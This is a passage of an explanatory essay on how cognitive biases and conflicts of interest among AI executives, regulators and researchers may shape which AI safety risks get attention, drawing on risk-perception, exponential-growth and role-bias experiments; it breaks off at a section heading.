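# Cognitive blind spots among AI decision-makers and which safety risks get attention

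## What counts as a blind spot, and how one can be shown

The decision-makers in artificial intelligence (AI) are the executives, regulators and researchers whose choices determine which dangers of the technology people study, act on or ignore. Executives decide what their companies build, test and release, regulators write and enforce the rules, and researchers determine how much is known about a danger by choosing which problems to study. The dangers range from hiring software that discriminates against women to catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, up to extinction. There isn't enough money or staff to address every danger, so some get little attention. Critics have argued since at least 2008 that decision-makers also have blind spots, so part of this neglect has psychological or organisational causes.

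A blind spot is a risk that a person or organisation fails to weigh even though the evidence for it was within reach. If a company overlooks a flaw that no available test could have revealed, that flaw does not count as a blind spot.

A danger may go unaddressed because of a blind spot or for one of three other reasons. Suppose a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models of its day, releases a model without testing whether it could help someone make a pathogen. The chief executive may have read the evidence and found it weak, for reasons she can state, which is honest disagreement. She may think the danger is real but keep quiet because a test would delay a profitable release, which is knowing neglect for gain. She may have investigated and correctly concluded that the model provides nothing beyond what a library book does. Or the question may never have come up, although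 her own staff had circulated studies on it. Only this last case is a blind spot, and outsiders who know only that the company released the model without the test can't tell which of the four occurred.

The four can be told apart by the traces they leave. Honest disagreement leaves arguments, and usually some idea of what would change the person's mind. A correct judgement belongs to a track record in which harms occur about as often as the estimates implied. Knowing neglect leaves a gap between what people say in private and in public. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, gives the example of oil companies that dismissed public concern about climate change "despite knowing better". A blind spot usually leaves no memo, estimate or stated reason, so it is the hardest of the four to document.

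Motivated reasoning, which means unknowingly weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, is hard to classify as either blindness or greed. Yampolskiy groups the oil companies with the man in Upton Sinclair's remark, whose salary depends on his not understanding something, but only the man has a blind spot. He does not understand, even though his not understanding benefits him. The oil companies, by Yampolskiy's account, did understand, so presenting the evidence more clearly would not have helped them.

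### Four points at which a warning can fail

Even when evidence of a danger is available, people may fail to notice it, believe it, pass it on or act on it. For example, a driver squinting into the sun may not see the oil light come on. A hotel guest may hear the fire alarm, assume it is a drill and go back to sleep. A babysitter may smell gas, open a window and forget to tell the parents. A homeowner may agree with the electrician that the wiring is dangerous but put off the repair for three years.

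The definition covers organisations as well as people because the babysitter noticed the gas and believed her nose, yet the household is still blind to the leak. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, describe how this can happen in a company that uses AI. Technical teams score each risk's likelihood and impact largely by intuition, and they make further subjective judgements when they translate the scores for executives. They also have a reason to call a risk manageable, since a high score may delay the launch or require them to pay for extra controls. Small concessions of this kind can lead to what sociologists call the normalisation of deviance, in which a breach of safety norms comes to seem normal because no disaster has followed. Murphy and Matthews base these points on general research about organisations, not on measurements of how much a warning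 is weakened before it reaches executives.

People who accept the science of AI risk but don't act on it may not have a blind spot. Yampolskiy counts their inaction as an implicit form of denial, but that seems hasty. A homeowner who compared the chance of a fire with the price of rewiring and chose to wait has weighed the risk, perhaps badly. He has a blind spot only if he accepted the danger but never considered it when budgeting.

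### Misses and false alarms

Even a perfectly attentive decision-maker will ignore some true warnings, because any rule for responding to warnings trades misses (real dangers ignored) against false alarms (harmless things treated as dangers). For example, a decision-maker might have 100 warnings, 10 of them true, and two possible rules for acting on them.

| | Strict rule | Lax rule |
|---|---|---|
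| Warnings acted on | 5 | 30 |
| True warnings among them | 4 | 9 |
| False alarms | 1 | 21 |
| Misses | 6 | 1 |

If M is the loss from a miss and F is the loss from a false alarm, the strict rule's total loss is 6M + F and the lax rule's is M + 21F. The lax rule is better when M + 21F < 6M + F, which simplifies to M > 4F, meaning that a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the total loss is 61F under the strict rule and 31F under the lax one. If it is twice as bad, the totals are 13F and 23F, so the strict rule is better.

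A miss does not by itself show a blind spot. In ordinary years, the follower of the lax rule looks like a worrier because 21 of her 30 responses turn out to be needless, while the follower of the strict rule is right four times out of five. A historian later finds six true warnings that the strict rule ignored and concludes that its follower had a blind spot. But if a miss did only three times as much harm as a false alarm, the strict rule was still the right one.

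When the risk is catastrophic, the arithmetic strongly favours acting on every warning. Acting on all 100 warnings gives 90 false alarms and no misses, which is better than the lax rule if a miss is more than 69 times as bad as a false alarm. Extinction presumably is. Yampolskiy argues that even the tiniest probability of superintelligent AI, multiplied by an infinite value, defeats scepticism. But such reasoning cannot rank warnings, because it gives the same result for every imaginable catastrophe.

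The example also assumes that the number of warnings stays the same, but a real rule would change it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, pointed out that if merely suggesting an existential risk (one that threatens human extinction) were enough to shut down a project, no scientist would ever suggest one again. He thought that outcome would be worse, and admitted that he did not know how to solve the problem.

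### Three yardsticks and their weaknesses

Anyone who claims that people underrate a risk needs some measure of it besides their own opinion. Showing a cognitive bias requires the same kind of independent measure. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) adopts a definition from psychology, on which a bias reliably distorts people's picture of the world relative to objective reality. Experimenters know the reality in a laboratory, but nobody knows the true size of the risk from future AI, so we can't tell whether people overestimate or underestimate it. In the paper's own examples, a film about killer robots may increase a viewer's fear, while the lack of any remembered extinction may reduce it.

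One could judge whether people had a blind spot by the later outcome, counting those who ignored a danger as wrong if it arrives. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been predictable once it is known, weakens this test. Yudkowsky recounts a 1975 experiment in which Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth gave five groups of students an account of an obscure 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. They told four of the groups a different ending each, did not tell the fifth how it ended, and asked everyone what probabilities they would have given to the four endings beforehand. Every group that had heard an ending gave it a substantially higher probability than the other groups did.

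In a second experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects blame, using a case based on a real lawsuit over a city's decision not to hire a watchman for its drawbridge. The instructions defined negligence as ignoring a foreseeable flood risk of more than 10%. Of the people given only the information the city had at the time, 76% thought a flood was so unlikely that no precaution was necessary. Of those also told that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent. Explicitly telling a further group to avoid hindsight bias made little difference, as 56% of them still found negligence.

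Yudkowsky draws a second lesson, about how much prevention requires. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, investigators traced the accident to a rubber seal that had shown earlier signs of trouble. To prevent the accident without hindsight, he argues, managers would have had to attend to every warning that looked as serious as that one. That would amount to following the lax rule above, which gives 21 false alarms.

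Using a record of past harms requires less guesswork about what people should have foreseen. It can show, for instance, that regulators neglect a kind of accident that keeps happening. But the record includes only harms that happened and that someone wrote down. Yudkowsky notes that humanity has never experienced an extinction event. Extinction therefore scores zero on this measure, and would until it happened.

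The remaining method is to compare decision-makers with a better-informed group. If the people who know most about a danger worry more than the decision-makers do, ignorance may explain the gap. But it is hard to say who knows most. Yampolskiy dismisses many sceptical AI researchers as the wrong experts because people who can build AI don't necessarily know how to make it safe, just as an expert on cement may not know where to put the emergency exits. This is a fair point, but people tend to take up safety research because the danger already worries them, so their greater worry may not come from knowing more.

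In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey with the same title as Yampolskiy's earlier one, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote an account of how this filter works. Only people persuaded by the first arguments go on to the deeper ones. If 1,000 people hear the basic case, 100 find it convincing and read on, and 90 of those stay convinced, a poll of the well-read would show 90% agreement. It would leave out the 900 who stopped early, some of them for good reasons. Yampolskiy argues in the earlier survey that an intelligent person can hardly study the best literature and remain unconvinced. That may be true, but the filter would create the same impression if the literature were wrong.

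### Where the charge came from

Yudkowsky's chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that also covered asteroids and physics disasters, and it uses AI mostly as an example. He reviewed laboratory findings on human error and argued that people make the same mistakes when thinking about the end of the world as when thinking about anything else, but with much higher stakes. He acknowledged that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risks yet existed. Seventeen years later, Davies and Roy-Stang extended his argument to AI developers, safety researchers and policymakers, but they too were still proposing experiments to test whether the biases affect these groups as predicted.

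In 2018, the AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted his own list of five biases that he expected to impair judgements of AI risk, including optimism bias and the illusion of control, for the paper *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. Psychology was then in a crisis over experiments that failed when others repeated them, so he chose effects that he believed had held up. The studies he cited for them all date from 2007 or earlier, before that crisis.

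Critch says he removed the list before publication at the request of a prospective co-author, who worried that academic AI researchers would be too unfamiliar with cognitive science. The co-author later left the paper, and Critch came to think he should have put the passage back. He posted it online on 3 December 2024. He also says that as late as 2018 it was very hard to get academics to agree on any acknowledgement that AI might threaten human survival, because they feared looking weird.

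If that is right, the episode is a small example of someone not passing on a warning. But it is also one man's recollection, six years later, of a disagreement with a person he does not name, and the reason he reports is an ordinary editorial one. In the draft, he also considered the opposite error, writing that overestimating the risk would deprive humanity of the technology's benefits. He saw no sign that such fear was holding AI back, since researchers had ample funds and were generally optimistic.

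### The opposite charge

Others say that fear of AI is itself a bias. At the Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008, James Hughes presented *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases* (2008), which proposed to classify the types of end-times belief that recur across cultures. Yampolskiy collects later terms from the critics' own writings: "technopanic", "AI anxiety", "paranoid", a "Frankenstein complex". Another term on his list, "sociotechnical blindness", places the blind spot in people who fear autonomous machines, because they fail to see the humans who design and run them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy add the sceptic Michael Shermer's claim that most AI doomsday prophecies rest on a false analogy between human nature and computer nature.

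Both surveys take a side. Yampolskiy says openly that he wants to reduce scepticism among AI researchers, and this aim affects his categories. He defines denial of AI risk as unwarranted doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus, yet when sceptics reply that most AI researchers are not worried, he answers that a vote doesn't settle facts. Neither he nor his opponents can consistently appeal to consensus when it supports them and dismiss it when it doesn't. The surveys are more useful as a catalogue of what each camp says about the other's psychology than as a judgement on which camp is right.

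Yudkowsky's rule for such disputes was to show the factual error first: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, is a good test of this rule because its author is a former believer who diagnoses no one else. The author blames that earlier belief on loaded language (a "self-driving" car sounds as if it has intentions, while a "pre-driven" one does not), a wish for cosmic significance, and a reluctance to write down small enough probabilities. All three explanations are plausible, but none bears on whether the risk is real. The author offered to cover the arguments about the risk itself in later posts, and the first commenter asked to read them.

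## Experiments on how people judge rare, unfamiliar and fast-growing dangers

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people misjudge rare, unfamiliar or fast-growing dangers by asking questions with known answers, such as how many Americans die of asthma each year, and measuring the errors. The dangers of AI may be all three, but few of the classic experiments involved AI, and most participants were students or members of the public. Applying the results to AI executives and regulators therefore requires assuming that they misjudge AI's dangers in similar ways.

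### Dread and unfamiliarity

In *Perception of risk*, Slovic (1987) reviewed a decade of studies in which he and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new or deadly they seemed. Many of the ratings were correlated, and two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for most of the pattern. A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many at once. It scores high on unfamiliarity if it seems new, invisible, poorly understood by science or slow to show its harm. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions, and bicycles scored high on neither.

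Slovic's group also asked members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation), students and 15 professional risk assessors to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. The League members and the students both ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it 20th. X-rays came 7th in the experts' ranking and 22nd in the League members'. Ratings of dread and lethality, together with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the lay judgements almost perfectly. The experts' judgements followed the number of deaths per year and were unrelated to any of the nine qualities studied.

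The lay people estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. They still ranked it as the riskiest because they were also considering what could happen in a disastrous year, so their ranking was not simply a factual mistake. That may be the better way to think about catastrophic risk from AI, because an expert who ranks technologies by deaths per year would put AI near the bottom until a catastrophe happened.

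Officials and the public disagree about more familiar dangers too. Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* describes a 1987 US Environmental Protection Agency study in which experts ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals highest among 31 environmental problems. In polls from about the same time, the public was most worried about chemical waste disposal and water pollution, and ranked indoor air pollution much lower. Such disagreement doesn't show which group is right. In 2001, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies comparing experts with lay people and found little evidence that the experts judged risks more accurately.

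If dread and unfamiliarity work the same way for AI risks as for other risks, people will focus most on engineered pandemics and machines that escape control, and less on software that unfairly rejects job applicants, which doesn't kill anyone and resembles familiar office routines.

### Liking a technology

People often judge a technology's risks by their overall feeling about it, a shortcut psychologists call the affect heuristic. Someone who likes a technology tends to rate its benefits high and its risks low, even though a very useful technology may also be very dangerous.

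Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested whether people judge risks and benefits by feeling in 2000, using nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They gave people information about only one side, for example that the benefits of nuclear power were high, and then asked about both. People who read that the benefits were high rated the risks lower, even though they had learned nothing about the risks. Reading that the risks were high made people rate the benefits lower. In another experiment, making people answer quickly strengthened the link between the two ratings, as one would expect if people use feeling in place of analysis. Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated the information experiment with a much larger sample two decades later and found the same effect.

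Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, uses the affect heuristic to explain the public's calm about AI. He imagines a breakthrough that makes nuclear power cheap and abundant but carries a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years. He thinks most people would hold off, yet AI development continues at great speed even though some AI researchers give comparable odds for their own technology. He explains that the word "nuclear" brings bombs and meltdowns to mind, whereas many people think of AI as a helpful everyday tool. This is commentary, and Wiggins reports no experiment. He also acknowledges that some people may be calm simply because they find the claims about AI's dangers preposterous.

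The affect heuristic should raise or lower a person's estimate of every AI risk at once. An engineer who loves the product may underrate both its errors and its potential for misuse. An illustrator who has lost work to image generators may overrate the chance that a chatbot will help someone make a pathogen, even though the two are unrelated.

### Dangers that come easily to mind

A person who can't look up how common a danger is may judge by how easily examples come to mind. This shortcut, called the availability heuristic, works well when memory is a fair sample of the world. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues showed in 1978 how it might go wrong. They asked people to estimate how many Americans died each year from 41 causes, and compared the answers with public health statistics. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also overestimated dramatic causes, such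 as tornadoes and homicide, compared with quiet ones that were about as common, such as asthma. On average, they thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many.

Newspaper coverage now seems a weaker explanation for this pattern than it once did. Barbara Combs and Slovic (1979) counted reports of deaths in two American newspapers and found that the coverage focused on the same violent causes that people overestimated. But when Thorsten Pachur, Ralph Hertwig and Florian Steinmann (2012) tested availability directly against the affect heuristic, they found that people's estimates mostly followed the deaths they could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances, and that deaths they had heard about in the media made almost no difference.

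A regulator who judges risks by how easily she remembers examples would therefore overrate AI harms that have happened to people she knows, such as a voice-cloning fraud that targeted a colleague. She would underrate harms that haven't happened to anyone yet and those that leave no memorable event. For example, rejected job applicants usually don't know when a program ranked them last.

### Rare events learned from experience

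In experiments, people who read a description of a risk tend to give rare events too much weight. But a pilot or a bank manager usually has to learn the probabilities from experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared the two situations in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). They gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa a set of choices between gambles. Half read the probabilities. The other half could press two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid, before choosing one to play for real money.

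In one problem, people chose between a certain 3 points and a gamble with an 80% chance of 4 points and a 20% chance of nothing. Only 36% of those who read a description of the gamble took it, compared with 88% of those who learned about it by pressing buttons. The second group chose as if the rare event, getting nothing, hardly mattered. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience underweight rare events.

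Part of the reason is that the students pressed the buttons a median of only 15 times per problem, so many saw the rare event seldom or never. When one option gave 32 points a tenth of the time, 18 of 25 students never saw the 32. Across the experiment, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than expected. Even if 1,000 people drew 20 times each, 392 would see a one-in-ten event less often than its true rate implies, and only 323 would see it more often.

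Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that sampling error explains the whole effect. They argued that the students had seen the rare event too seldom, and weighted the odds in their samples much as people weight odds that they read. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, looked for underweighting beyond sampling error. The difference between decisions from description and decisions from experience is well established. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, pooled data from 28 publications on it. Under either explanation, a clean record misleads a company deciding whether to release a model.

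If each release of a new model carried a 2% chance of a serious accident, a company would have about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of getting through 20 releases without one. The staff at about two out of three such companies would never have seen a serious accident. Reading the true figure might not protect them for long. In later experiments of this type, Ido Erev, a co-author of the Haifa study, and his colleagues told people that they could accept a sure loss of 1 or a one-in-20 chance of losing 20. People tended to take the sure loss at first, but came to prefer the gamble after fewer than five rounds with feedback.

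Hertwig and colleagues suggest that doctors and parents disagree about vaccines because they learn about the risks differently. Parents read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccination, while few doctors have ever seen a case. AI developers, who work with the models every day without disaster, may be like the doctors, and people who read about "a 10% chance of extinction" in a newspaper may be like the parents. If so, the readers may give the figure too much weight and the developers too little. But the doctors' advice on vaccines is sound, so the group with more experience isn't always the one that is wrong.

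### Numbers too large to feel

In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups what they would pay to prevent migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. They told one group that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and the third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. This is scope insensitivity, which means that people's judgements don't grow with the size of what is at stake. The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil, and their feeling about that bird determines how much they would pay.

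The study is less decisive than its fame suggests. Its questions also described each number as a share of the whole bird population, from much less than 1% to about 2%, and people may have reacted to shares that all sounded tiny. Exxon, which faced damage claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, paid for the research and had reason to welcome evidence that such surveys were meaningless. Richard Carson's 1997 review of the literature found that in most surveys people did offer to pay more for larger benefits. Their offers rarely rose in proportion to the benefit, however, and that weaker version of the finding is fairly safe.

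Scope insensitivity would make people overlook the difference between a bad AI accident and the end of humanity. Many companies score the severity of a risk from 1 to 5, and an accident that kills 1,000 people and one that kills everybody may both get a 5. Scope insensitivity can also make people overvalue small harms. The first group offered 4 cents per bird and the third less than a twentieth of a cent, and the mistake may have been the higher figure.

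### Optimism and the feeling of control

In 1980 Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their chances of 42 life events with those of their classmates. On average they rated themselves 20% less likely than others to suffer bad events, such as developing a drinking problem, and 15% more likely to enjoy good ones. Many later studies have found the same optimism bias, but Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that the method can show this bias where none exists. Suppose that 10 students in a class of 100 will develop a drinking problem and that everyone knows their own future. Ninety will correctly say that their risk is below average and only ten will correctly say that theirs is above it, so the class as a whole will look optimistic.

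Critch included optimism bias in his 2018 list because developers who release a dangerous system would die along with everyone else. Weinstein's finding doesn't quite apply to extinction, because it concerns people's belief that they are safer than their peers, and extinction would kill everyone. It applies better to rivalry between frontier AI companies. If each company believes that its own precautions are better than average, they can't all be right, and each may underestimate its own chance of causing an accident.

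People may also overestimate their influence over events, which psychologists call the illusion of control. In a 1975 experiment, Ellen Langer sold office workers $1 lottery tickets, letting some choose their ticket while others were given one. The choosers later asked for $8.67 on average to sell their ticket and the others $1.96, though every ticket had the same chance of winning. A 1996 meta-analysis covered 53 experiments on the illusion. But in 2021 Joowon Klusowski, Deborah Small and Joseph Simmons reported 17 experiments, with more than 10,000 participants, in which choosing rarely made people think they were more likely to win. Langer's choosers may have asked for more because they had grown attached to the tickets they picked.

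The illusion of control is one of the weaker points in the case against AI developers. If they have it, it would make them too confident that a model will do what they intended, because they chose its training data and wrote its instructions. People with no control, such as passengers who can't brake a driverless car, may have too little confidence, since lack of control is one of the qualities that raise dread in Slovic's studies.

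### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate a quantity that keeps doubling, has more direct evidence. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every six months. A forecaster who has watched it reach 2 predicts it will keep rising by 1 every six months.

| Time from start | Straight line | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 2 |
| 1 year | 3 | 4 |
| 2 years | 5 | 16 |
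| 3 years | 7 | 64 |
| 5 years | 11 | 1,024 |

After one year her forecast is off by only 1, so her method still seems reasonable. After two years she expects 5 but the true value is 16, and after five years the true value is 93 times her forecast.

When a quantity doubles every six months, updating a straight-line forecast with new data doesn't correct the error. If a forecaster redraws the line every six months through the two latest readings, she predicts that the next reading will be one and a half times the current one, but it turns out to be double the current one. Each of these forecasts is a quarter too low, which is easy to excuse. But her forecast for two years ahead is always three times the current value, when it should be sixteen times.

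Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first known experiment on people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth in 1975. They showed people the early values of exponentially growing series and asked them to predict a later value intuitively. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the answers to fall below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to people beforehand did not improve their answers.

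Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), set out the formula that fitted those answers. If a series multiplies by e^b each year, people continue it as if it multiplied by αe^(βb). β is the share of the growth rate that they take into account, and α, usually close to 1, doesn't depend on the growth rate. For most people β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph.

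One of their examples is an index that runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years, so b is 1. Five years later it should reach 22,026. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person would multiply by about 1.22 each year instead of 2.72 and estimate 403, which is lower than the 613 given by extending a straight line through the last two values. With β at 0.04, the value for a graph, the estimate would be 181.

People extrapolate better when they see the same process as a shrinking quantity. Timmers and Wagenaar suggest, for instance, giving the land available per person instead of the population size. When they showed students falling series, β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65 for the median student, and about a quarter of the students extrapolated correctly. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978) found that longer series don't help. These results suggest that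 a chart of AI progress with many points may mislead people as badly as one with few, and that it might be better to plot the falling cost of a given task.

#### Evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic

The pandemic let researchers test the bias on a danger that people cared about. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) questioned 459 students at Swiss universities in March 2020, when Switzerland's schools and most of its shops were closed. The students read about a country with 974 infections and estimated, without a calculator, how many there would be in 30 days. Some were told that infections grew by 26% a day and others that they doubled every three days, which is the same rate.

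The correct answer was about 1 million. The median answer was 15,000 among students who saw the growth rate and 256,000 among those who saw the doubling time. In the first group, 90% guessed too low, compared with 67% in the second. Stating growth as a doubling time therefore reduced the error, but the median answer was still too low by a factor of about four.

Asking other students how long the country would take to reach 1 million infections helped more. Their median answer was 30 days, which is correct. Thirty is a round number and so easy to guess, but students who saw doubling times also gave a correct median answer, 80 days, for a slower epidemic. A policymaker may get a better answer by asking when an AI system will reach a given level of capability than by asking how capable it will be in two years.

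The students were worst at judging the benefit of slowing the epidemic down. Measures that cut daily growth from 26% to 9% would have prevented about 985,000 infections in 30 days. The median estimate was 8,600 among students shown growth rates and 82,000 among those shown doubling times. *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), a further analysis by the same researchers, found that these estimates were further off than the students' errors about growth itself would predict. People who make this mistake would undervalue early restraints on anything that grows quickly, and might reject a slowdown even after accepting that the danger was real.

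*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in the same month. In the first, people recalled the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. They put the early figures too high and the later ones too low, and so underestimated the growth by 45.7%. In the third, everyone learned that cases were doubling every three days and then estimated the total 15 days ahead. Those who had to estimate in three-day steps gave final figures 173% higher than those who went straight to the final total, and were more willing to support social distancing.

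A three-sentence warning about the bias also helped in the second experiment, although such warnings had failed in most earlier research. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people were more willing to learn because the threat was personal and constantly in the news. But the Swiss students saw the same news, and those who knew about the bias still made the error. So briefing officials on exponential growth may not be enough. Having them write down each doubling is more likely to work.

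All of this assumes that the doubling continues. Epidemics slow down as fewer people are left to infect, and projecting three-day doubling for a year would predict more cases than there are humans. In AI, the same bias would lead people to underestimate any danger that grows with a steadily doubling capability, but forecasters' scored forecasts are needed to check whether they have underestimated AI.

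### From students to experts

There is some evidence that expertise doesn't remove these errors. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a systematic review, cites studies that found this bias even among people with advanced education in mathematics. Mark Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues tested 107 traders at London investment banks in 2003 with a computer game in which pressing keys had no effect on a moving index. The traders who felt most in control of the index earned less in their jobs.

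Slovic argued that experts rely on intuition, and make many of the same mistakes as the public, when a question goes beyond their data. The risk assessors he studied could use death statistics for X-rays and bicycles. No such statistics exist for a loss of control over AI, so an AI expert may know a great deal about neural networks and still guess at the risk much as a student would.

The experiments also leave out much of what protects experts from these errors at work. Schonger and Sele asked their students not to use calculators and paid them the same amount whether they were right or wrong. An AI company has spreadsheets, plots growth on logarithmic scales (where steady doubling appears as a straight line) and can lose billions by misjudging how fast its models improve. Intuition matters most there when people decide what to calculate. An analyst who calculates the growth of computing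 power will get it right, but nobody may ask her to calculate how fast the number of people able to misuse it is growing.

Experiments on AI developers and policymakers themselves, of the kind Davies and Roy-Stang proposed, would not be hard to run. Researchers could describe the growth of an AI capability to half of a group of officials as a yearly percentage and to the other half as the equivalent doubling time, then ask both how soon they would want a rule in place.

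### Biases that pull in opposite directions

Dread, unfamiliarity and reading its probability in a report would lead an official to overrate the risk that a chatbot helps a terrorist make a pathogen. Years of uneventful use, liking the product and failing to see how fast the models improve would lead her to underrate it. Because the experiments don't measure these effects on a common scale, they can't show whether she would end up too worried or too calm, and a critic who already knows her opinion can pick a bias that explains it either way.

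The experiments better support a narrower prediction, that a single frightening case should attract more attention than a dull harm that affects far more people, regardless of which the evidence ranks as more serious. Dread and easily recalled examples draw attention to vivid dangers, and scope insensitivity makes people respond too little to the number affected. The same people could therefore give too much attention to a film-like machine revolt and too little to a gradual loss of human control over banks, courts and armies, although both are catastrophic risks.

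## Experiments on self-interest and group pressure

People with a stake in an answer may get it wrong while honestly trying to get it right. To study this, psychologists usually assign people a side in a dispute at random and then ask for their impartial opinion. This method can detect bias even when nobody knows the right answer, as with the size of the risk from AI. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, points out that if the estimates of two randomly assigned sides differ systematically, at least one side must be wrong.

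A stake in the outcome can distort a judgement through steps that each seem reasonable. Suppose a model is dangerous and a company's safety test detects this 80% of the time, so staff who run the test once miss the danger 20% of the time. Staff who hope for a pass may accept every pass, repeat every fail in case something went wrong, and go by the second result. They then also miss the danger when the first test detects it and the repeat doesn't, which happens 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2) and brings the total to 36%. They can do this without lying, and can defend it as good practice because repeating failed tests also reduces false alarms.

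### Taking a side

In 1993, George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave 160 students the same file from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. Half the students played the motorcyclist and half the driver. Before negotiating, they guessed what a judge had awarded and named a settlement that a neutral person would consider fair. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that the motorcyclists' guesses were $14,527 higher on average than the drivers', and their fair settlements were $17,709 higher. The judge had awarded $30,560.

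The researchers then varied when students learned which side they were on. When students knew before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they found out afterwards. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude that people evaluate information selectively as they take it in. They also found the bias outside the laboratory, in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

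The size of the effect is less certain. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the timing experiment and found a much smaller difference in the same direction. They call the replication successful, but their Bayesian analysis favours the hypothesis that timing has no effect on settlement.

Spamann's experiment is better evidence that taking a side changes beliefs. He had 391 law students argue a mock Supreme Court case on insider trading and then predict who would win. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued against it. In most classes, the students had received their roles less than an hour earlier. They made their predictions after the argument, when they had nothing left to gain from believing in their side. An employee who spends a month writing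 the case for releasing a model may therefore come to believe it even if she owns no shares.

Experienced lawyers make costly errors too. Stark and Milyavsky describe a study of 2,000 civil trials in California, in which 61% of plaintiffs and 24% of defendants had rejected a settlement offer better than what they got in court. These errors cost plaintiffs $43,100 on average and defendants $1.14 million. Lawyers with more experience did no better. These figures overstate how often lawyers misjudge cases because they exclude cases that settled.

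### Auditors and hired advisers

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms. The auditors read five cases in which a company had presented its accounts in a doubtful way that the rules did not clearly allow or forbid. Those who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The auditors were probably cautious, since all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, a firm that had collapsed after a criminal conviction. If an AI company's staff showed the same bias, they would approve eight more of every 100 doubtful safety cases than people working for an outsider would.

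In a second experiment, members of the public advised either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. They then gave a private estimate of its value and earned a bonus if it was close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by only $130,000.

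Some of these advisers received a fixed fee of $9. Others received $3 plus either a payment that depended on the sale price or the chance of future business worth up to $10. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private estimates. Banning an AI company's staff from owning its shares might therefore leave much of the bias in place, because even advisers on a fixed fee favoured their clients. But the experiment could easily have missed an effect of money, because it had only 56 advisers and a few dollars at stake, while some AI staff own shares worth millions. The same bias should affect outside testers whom the company hires. It should also affect staff at a charity that raises money by warning about AI, but in the opposite direction.

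Regulators often have to rely on experts who have a stake in the outcome, because the people who know most about an industry tend to work in it. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which had the authority to set accounting standards but generally relied on the accounting industry to write them. Moore and colleagues argue that most professionals don't notice the gradual pressure to slant their conclusions, a process they call moral seduction. If they are right, an AI company's experts may sincerely give a regulator an estimate of the risk that is too low.

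Some of the industry's behaviour was deliberate. When the Commission proposed in 2000 to stop auditors from selling certain consulting services to the companies they audited, the large accounting firms lobbied against the plan and greatly increased their political donations. The final rule let them keep selling the services as long as their clients disclosed the fees.

### Whether skill protects people

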